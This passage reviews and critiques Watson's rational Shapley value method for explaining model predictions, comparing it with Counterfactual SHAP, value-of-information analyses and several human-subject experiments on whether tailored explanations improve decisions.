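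The explanations matter even less to Bert and Ernie. The low-fat diet is better for Bert whether or not his predicted score falls, and the same is true of the low-carbohydrate diet for Ernie. Neither man would switch diets however likely he thought a fall was, so neither needs an explanation to choose.

Borrowing less and repaying sooner have identical utilities for Ruth. Watson says the attributions guide her towards repaying sooner, but in his formula both actions have the value $3p-1$, however the attributions change $p$.

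For the patients and for Ruth, the trouble is that the formula uses one credence for all the actions. This is reasonable for the defendant, since suing does not affect whether COMPAS is biased. Ruth's hypothesis is about the result of her own action, and repaying sooner may well have a better chance of success than borrowing less. The formula can allow for this if the credence depends on the action:

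$$r(\tilde z)=\max_a\sum_h p(h\mid a,\phi(\tilde z))\,u(a,h).$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the attributions lead Ruth to expect a 0.7 chance of approval if she repays sooner and a 0.4 chance if she borrows less. Repaying sooner is then worth 3 × 0.7 − 1 = 1.1 and borrowing less is worth 0.2, so the explanation breaks the tie. An explanation could now also change Bert's mind. If the low-fat diet had only a 0.2 chance of bringing his score below 265, it would be worth 0.2 to him, less than the 0.3 that a low-carbohydrate diet with a 0.9 chance would be worth.

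The repaired formula needs a separate probability for each action, which a Shapley value does not provide. A bank could get the new prediction directly by entering a shorter loan into the model. Attributions would be more useful to someone like Ruth, who can't run the model herself, if she can turn them into reasonable estimates.

### Confirmation bias

Watson anticipates the objection that people could search through comparison groups until they find attributions that support what they already wanted. He gives three answers:

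- Some searches will fail because no case meets the conditions. There may be no successful applicants with a certain set of fixed features, for example, and that is worth knowing.
- A group with only a few cases gives unstable attributions. A proper statistical test would take the uncertainty into account and make it hard to rely on a handful of unusual cases.
- People will disagree about the right conditions. An applicant and a bank manager may differ on whether she can change her credit score, so everyone should state their choices openly, as Bayesian statisticians do with their prior probabilities.

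These are sensible precautions, but they don't remove a bias that the algorithm itself introduces. Suppose the defendant tries two comparison groups, both large and both openly described. The first raises his credence in bias to 0.8, so suing is worth 6 × 0.8 − 1 = 3.8. The second lowers it to 0.1, so suing is worth −0.4 and his best action is to do nothing, for a reward of 0. The algorithm returns the first set of attributions and drops the second.

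Neither group is empty or small, so the first two answers do not apply. Openness would help only if the defendant also disclosed the rejected group, but the algorithm outputs only the selected one. If the second comparison was the better guide, he now brings a lawsuit with a negative expected utility, which the discarded attributions would have led him to avoid. The bias arises because the algorithm ranks explanations after computing their results, and favorable results raise the reward. Choosing the comparison in advance, by its value of information, would avoid this bias.

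### Less tidy decisions

Watson also considers the objection that his examples are too neat, since real people may not know all their options or the possible results, let alone have a utility for each combination. He replies that the examples are illustrations and that the method can handle larger problems. He says the limits he faced were in drawing enough random samples and estimating conditional distributions, and he expects more computing power and better generative models to help with both. He accepts that faster methods may suit developers who are still debugging a model, but thinks decisions about justice, health or money are worth the extra time.

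This reply mostly addresses computation, but the objection mostly concerns the judgements people must make. Even with a faster computer, Ruth would still have to decide how much she dislikes saving and how far an attribution of −0.115 should change her expectations. Watson suggests elsewhere in the thesis that software could gradually learn someone's utilities from how they rank options. Otherwise, he leaves these judgements to the user, along with the choice of comparison groups.

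Albini, Long and colleagues (2022) criticised the method in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, presented at the same conference as Watson's paper. They credited him with a theoretical framework for preferences and beliefs, but objected that it gives no concrete guidance on how to select the comparison group, update the reward after seeing the attributions, or translate the attributions into changes to the input. Without that guidance, a computer can solve the problem only if a person takes part at each step.

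### Counterfactual SHAP

Their own method, Counterfactual SHAP, replaces the asker's choices with a fixed rule, so nobody has to state utilities or credences. To explain a rejection, it finds the 100 most similar training cases that the model accepted and uses them as the comparison group, with the marginal distribution. It also shows which way to change each feature. If the group's average income is higher than the applicant's, for instance, the advice is to raise income.

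Albini and colleagues tested this on home-equity credit, Lending Club loans and wine quality, with up to 4,000 rejected cases from each dataset. They simulated a user who changed only the few features that counted most against the case, moving each in the direction the explanation suggested, until the model's decision changed. They measured the total distance moved in percentiles of each feature, so that features such as income and age were comparable. They then took the percentage of cases in which Counterfactual SHAP led to a shorter distance than standard SHAP, and subtracted the percentage in which it led to a longer one.

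They report that Counterfactual SHAP did better than its competitors on all three datasets. The table shows its margin, in percentage points, over the strongest competitor, SHAP with a comparison group drawn from all the accepted cases.

| Dataset | User changes 1 feature | Up to 3 features | Up to 5 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit | −1.0 | 6.3 | 6.4 |
| Lending Club | −7.8 | 5.0 | 17.1 |
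| Wine quality | 7.9 | 15.2 | 9.7 |

The method's advantage on this measure is often small, and it reverses on both credit datasets when the user changes only the top feature. A lender that tells applicants only the main reason for a refusal would do slightly better with the simpler comparison.

The size of the comparison group mattered more. When the group was only the nearest accepted case, the five-feature margin on home-equity credit fell from 6.4 to −31.7. This supports Watson's view that one nearest counterfactual is too arbitrary a basis for an explanation. A group of 1,000 also did badly, at least on the wine data, where the five-feature margin was −37.0.

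Two features of the test favour Counterfactual SHAP. The method selects similar cases by the same percentile distance that the main test uses as the cost, although the results held up when Albini and colleagues measured the cost differently. It also gives each user directions based on their own comparison group, while the competitors had to use one set for everybody, based on correlations in the whole dataset. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the directions rather than the attributions. The users were also simulated, and Albini and colleagues say they have not solved the problem of predicting how people respond to explanations.

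In a follow-up, *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations*, Albini, Sharma and colleagues (2023) asked whether Shapley values are needed once someone has a set of counterfactuals. The simplest alternative is to count how often each feature changes. They compared the two methods on a model that accepts a case if feature 1 is present together with either feature 2 or both 3 and 4. In the counterfactual, features 1 to 5 are all absent, so counting gives each the same importance, 1/5. The Shapley values are 7/12, 3/12, 1/12, 1/12 and 0. Feature 1 gets the highest value because it is always required for acceptance, and feature 5 gets 0 because the model doesn't use it.

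They also proved that the two approaches coincide when the Shapley calculation uses only the model's yes-or-no decision and every change in each counterfactual is necessary. Undoing any of the changes then restores the original decision, so the changed features share the credit equally. Counting gives the same result once each counterfactual's scores are scaled to add up to 1. In tests on two of the credit datasets and a census dataset, the different versions of Counterfactual SHAP performed about equally well, but the results of counting depended heavily on whether the counterfactuals contained unnecessary changes. Watson's comparison cases are real people who may differ from the asker in many irrelevant ways, so he has good reason to summarise them with Shapley values.

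## Whether explanations fitted to a decision help people decide

Watson judges an explanation by the decision it leads to, but he didn't test whether people decide better with rational Shapley values, and no later test on people is known. Other researchers have made little use of the method. Albini and colleagues criticised it while proposing their own method. Bucur's lecture slides, *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values*, list it as an extension of causal Shapley values, which Bucur helped to develop. The slides also cite Watson for the advice to use the interventional distribution when explaining a causal process.

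The best evidence therefore comes from experiments on related explanations. Three recent papers report or re-analyse such experiments. None cites Watson, although two use the same decision theory as he does.

### The value of information

Decision theory has a standard measure of how useful a signal is, the value of information. It is the gain in expected utility from being able to see the signal before acting:

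$$\mathrm{VOI}=\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\max_a\,\mathbb{E}[u(a,h)\mid s]\Big]-\max_a\,\mathbb{E}[u(a,h)].$$

The first term is the expected utility of the best action after seeing the signal's result $s$, averaged over the possible results. The second term is the expected utility of the best action without the signal.

One example is the defendant who is thinking of suing the makers of COMPAS. If his credence that the program is biased is $p$, suing is worth $6p-1$ to him and not suing is worth 0. He starts at $p=0.5$, so suing is worth 2. Suppose an explanation works like a test for bias that is equally reliable whether or not the program is biased.

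| How often the test is right | His credence after each result | Utility of his best action | Average | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.8 or 0.2 | 3.8 or 0.2 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.9 or 0.1 | 4.4 or 0 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| Always | 1 or 0 | 5 or 0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The 80% test is worth nothing because he sues whatever it shows. It can lower his credence only to 0.2, where suing is still worth slightly more than doing nothing. The 90% test can lower his credence to 0.1, where suing would be worth −0.4, so he drops the case and avoids that loss. Even a perfect test is worth only 0.5 to him, because suing is already a good bet without it.

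Watson's reward is the utility of the best action after one particular result. If the 80% test points to bias, the reward rises from 2 to 3.8, although the test was worthless. If the 90% test points the other way, the reward falls to 0, although this is the only result of that test that improves his decision. The reward therefore depends on how favorable the result is as well as how useful it is for the decision.

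Averaging the reward over all the results he considers possible, before he sees any of them, would solve this. The average equals the value of information plus 2, which is the utility of acting without the signal, so it ranks comparison groups by their usefulness. The averages in Watson's rationality axiom are taken over comparison cases, not possible results.

Choosing a comparison group in this way also guards against confirmation bias. If the defendant updates correctly, his credence after the test will on average equal his credence before it, 0.5, whatever the signal, so he can't pick a group that he expects to raise it. But he must say in advance how likely each set of attributions would be if COMPAS were biased and if it were not, which few defendants could do.

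### What an ideal agent gains from an explanation

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, use the value of information to evaluate explanations in general. They write $R_V$ for the expected utility of an ideal agent who sees the information $V$ before acting, and $R_\varnothing$ for that of an agent who knows only how common each outcome is. They then define three values:

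- The theoretic value is $R_X-R_\varnothing$, where $X$ stands for the features of the case. It is the most that anyone could gain by using the features perfectly.
- The human-complementary value is $R_X-R_{A^H}$, where $A^H$ stands for the decisions people make without the explanation. It is what an ideal agent could still gain from the features beyond the information those decisions already contain.
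- The behavioural value is how much better real people decide with the explanation than without it, which a randomised experiment can measure.

The theoretic value depends on the decision, not the explanation, so researchers can calculate it before they design an explanation. If it is near zero, no explanation can help much. This check would have ruled out Watson's example of Bert and Ernie, because each man has a diet that suits him better whatever he learns.

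Guo and colleagues also prove that an ideal agent who knows the features and the prediction gains nothing from an explanation. Their proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which says that if one can produce signal B from signal A without knowing anything more about the truth, then A is worth at least as much as B in every decision. An agent can compute the explanation from the features and the prediction, so having those two is worth at least as much as having all three. The reverse also holds, because an agent who has all three can ignore the explanation. The two sets of information are therefore worth the same. By the same argument, an ideal agent who has all the model's inputs doesn't need its prediction either.

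Unlike this ideal agent, real people don't know exactly how features, predictions and explanations relate to the truth. Guo and colleagues describe two ways an explanation could help them. Someone who perceives the features imprecisely may find a summary easier to use. Someone who understands the features but chooses carelessly may use the explanation to judge when the prediction is likely to be right.

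Another reason Watson's asker can benefit, even if she is perfectly rational, is that she does not know the model. Suppose the loan applicant with income 5, savings 4 and a score of 14 knows that the lender uses one of two formulas. Both give her a score of 14, so she can't work out which one it is from her features and score, but she can from her attributions. The table compares her with the whole population, whose mean income is 4 and mean savings are 5.

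| Formula | Attribution to income | Attribution to savings | Score with 1 more income | Score with 1 more savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × income + savings | +2 | −1 | 16 | 15 |
| income + 2 × savings + 1 | +1 | −2 | 15 | 16 |

The lender approves scores of 16 and above, and the applicant has time to raise only one of the two features by one unit. If she thinks the formulas are equally likely, she has a 0.5 chance of choosing the right feature. Once she sees the attributions, she is certain to choose it. If approval has a utility of 1 to her and refusal 0, the explanation raises her expected utility by 0.5. The proof does not cover her case, because her attributions depend on the unknown formula as well as on her features and score.

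However, the example helps her a lot by telling her that only two formulas are possible and which attributions each would produce. Guo and colleagues point out that someone who knows nothing about how features and predictions relate to the truth has no basis for judging an explanation, unless the explanation states directly how likely the prediction is to be right. Watson's reward assumes that the asker has this background knowledge, because it uses her credences given the attributions.

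### Earlier experiments re-analysed

Guo and colleagues applied their framework to two earlier experiments. In one, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Some saw a heatmap highlighting the words that most influenced a model's prediction, some saw similar reviews as examples, and some saw a heatmap highlighting random words. The table shows how much each explanation raised the share of correct answers.

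| Explanation | Gain in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Similar reviews | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| Random heatmap | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |

Random highlights contain no information about how the model works, yet they helped almost as much as real ones. Perhaps any highlighting makes people read more carefully, or trust the model more. Without the random heatmap, a researcher would have credited the whole gain of 0.10 to the explanation, though its content may account for only 0.03 of it, or none. No one has run this check on rational Shapley values. An experiment on them would need a group that sees made-up attributions.

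In the other experiment, participants judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive or negative. Four kinds of explanation changed their accuracy by between −0.02 and 0.01. People can already do this task well, and the explanations contained almost no useful information that participants' unaided decisions lacked. Guo and colleagues say their framework would have predicted the result, which is plausible, but they made the calculation after the result was known.

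They also ran a small audit, which is closer to the defendant's problem because the question was about the model itself. They trained one language model on toxic comments and another without them. A judge saw a prompt and the text one of the models had generated, and had to decide whether that model had been trained on toxic comments. Adding descriptions of the one or two most important patterns in the model's internal activity did not change the judge's accuracy, but adding five raised it by 0.04. An explanation can thus help answer a question about a model, though the judge here was another language model, not a person.

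Another demonstration used hospital records and chest X-rays to examine the decision whether to order a biopsy, with heart disease as the unknown. An ideal agent learned more about the disease from the most similar earlier patients than from SHAP, whether the model had given those patients the same prediction or a different one. This suggests a possible drawback of Watson's approach, since summarising comparison cases as attributions can discard useful information. But the measure assumes an agent who can make full use of the cases, and Watson proposed the summary because people can't read hundreds of them.

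### Comparing with cases of a chosen output

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested an explanation much closer to Watson's. They compared eight versions of the Shapley value with each other and with no explanation. Their 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews across five datasets. One dataset was the German credit data that Watson used, and another contained real card payments.

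For each case, participants saw the model's risk score and the raw data. When there was an explanation, they also saw a bar chart of the four largest attributions and short reasons such as "Age value of 70 is high". They then classified the case as a risk or not, and said how confident they were and whether the explanation was clear. The screen layout was the same for every version.

The version closest to Watson's, which Oliveira e Silva and colleagues call "Filtered Conditional", uses only comparison cases whose output falls in a chosen range. The table compares it with three others. An odds ratio above 1 means that a correct decision or higher confidence was more likely than with no explanation, or that a clear rating was more likely than with the average explanation.

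| Version | Accuracy | Clarity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with a chosen output | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.30 |
| Generated counterfactuals | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
| Marginal | 0.76 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.58 |

A clarity ratio of 0.68 is a noticeable drop. If participants found 80% of average explanations clear, they would find about 73% of these clear. None of the eight versions reliably changed accuracy. For the version closest to Watson's, the reported standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.54 to 1.15, so it could have lowered accuracy considerably or raised it a little.

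Several versions made participants more confident without making them more accurate. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, where people rely too much on a machine's output. The reward in Watson's method likewise rises with the defendant's confidence, whether or not the defendant is right.

The same version did very well on some automated tests. It concentrated its attributions on the fewest features, and its attributions differed most between cases on opposite sides of the model's decision threshold, so its explanations were short and focused on the contrast. However, its attributions also changed the most when the inputs changed slightly. None of the study's automated measures predicted higher clarity or confidence.

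The result counts against the idea that comparing people with a chosen group automatically makes an explanation clearer. It is weaker evidence against Watson's full method, for three reasons:

- The researchers set the range of outputs. Participants didn't choose their own contrastive outcome or fixed features, and they did not know which version they were seeing. Many of them may have misread the bars because they didn't know what the case was being compared with. Someone who had asked "Why was I refused rather than approved?" would know.
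- Participants were reviewing other people's cases. They had to predict whether a case was risky, which is a different task from working out how to get a loan or whether to sue.
- The study left out causal Shapley values, which Watson recommends for planning, because they take too long to compute for this kind of work.

The better clarity rating for generated counterfactuals also suggests that contrast alone was not the problem.

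### Putting the payoff inside the Shapley value

*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) builds decision theory into feature attributions. Its method, ILIV-SHAP (ILIV stands for instance-level information value), shows which features give the model's prediction information that people lack.

ILIV-SHAP divides up the extra payoff from adding the prediction to a person's own judgement, rather than the gap between the prediction and the baseline. To value a set of known features, it first calculates the expected prediction given those features alone. It then calculates how much better an ideal agent would do with that prediction and a person's unaided guess than with the guess alone. The Shapley formula divides the total gain among the features. Utility is therefore part of the value function, whereas Watson uses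 it only to choose the comparison group.

The researchers tested the method on 421 people in the United States, who guessed the prices of houses in Ames, Iowa. Each participant priced 12 houses from six features, then revised the guesses after seeing a model's predictions. More accurate guesses earned a larger bonus. The researchers relabelled two of the features, the year of remodelling and the quality of materials, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and rescaled their values so that participants could not interpret them.

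One model used all six features, so it had information that participants couldn't use. The other used only the four that participants understood. The researchers added noise to the six-feature model's data to make the two models about equally accurate. Participants saw no explanation, SHAP values, or SHAP values with the features where ILIV-SHAP was high highlighted. The table shows how far the average error fell between the first and second guesses, in percentage points of the house price.

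| Model | No explanation | SHAP | SHAP with ILIV-SHAP highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six features | 5.96 | 5.88 | 6.94 |
| Four features | 6.33 | 6.22 | 5.31 |

With the six-feature model, the highlights reduced the error by about one point more than SHAP or no explanation did. This is the clearest sign in these studies that fitting an explanation to a decision can help people. But the result comes from only 218 of the participants, and the task was designed to give the model information that people lacked. Guo, Wu and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept.

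With the four-feature model, the order was reversed, and participants who saw the highlights improved least. The paper doesn't discuss this reversal. Features X and Y always got zero from this model, so the highlights could only mark features participants already understood. The highlights may have led people to change guesses they should have kept. Averaged across the two models, all three conditions fall between 6.05 and 6.15, so the highlights gave no overall advantage.

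The differences are also less certain than they look. The reported intervals match a calculation that treats each participant's 12 answers as independent. Since some people are consistently better at this task than others, the intervals should probably be wider.

ILIV-SHAP was not fitted to each user either, because the researchers estimated what people already know from the guesses of an earlier group of participants. Watson's method requires users to state their own credences. This approach doesn't, but it also doesn't account for differences in what individual users know.

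### Learning what an explanation means

Larger reviews give little reason to expect explanations to help by default. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), found that explanations did not significantly improve decisions made with AI. It covered 106 experiments, which reported 370 effect sizes. Guo, Ustun and Hullman cite this finding but say the meta-analysis covered 370 studies.

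A later reanalysis, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, counts 74 studies in the same meta-analysis, presumably because some papers reported several experiments. People and AI together tended to do better than the better of the two alone in studies that combined explanations with feedback on whether decisions had turned out well, and worse in studies that gave explanations without feedback. The studies differed in other ways too, so feedback may not be the cause, but the result is what one would expect if people have to learn how far to trust an explanation.

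People don't use information as ideal agents would. Guo, Wu and colleagues re-analysed an experiment in which 5,524 people tried to spot fake videos. The model's predictions contained about 65% of the useful information available, and people's unaided judgements about 15%. After people saw the predictions, their judgements contained only about 30%.

An auditor who checks many models might learn from experience how much a set of attributions should change her credences. Ruth is applying for one loan and the defendant is considering one lawsuit, so neither would have much chance to learn this.
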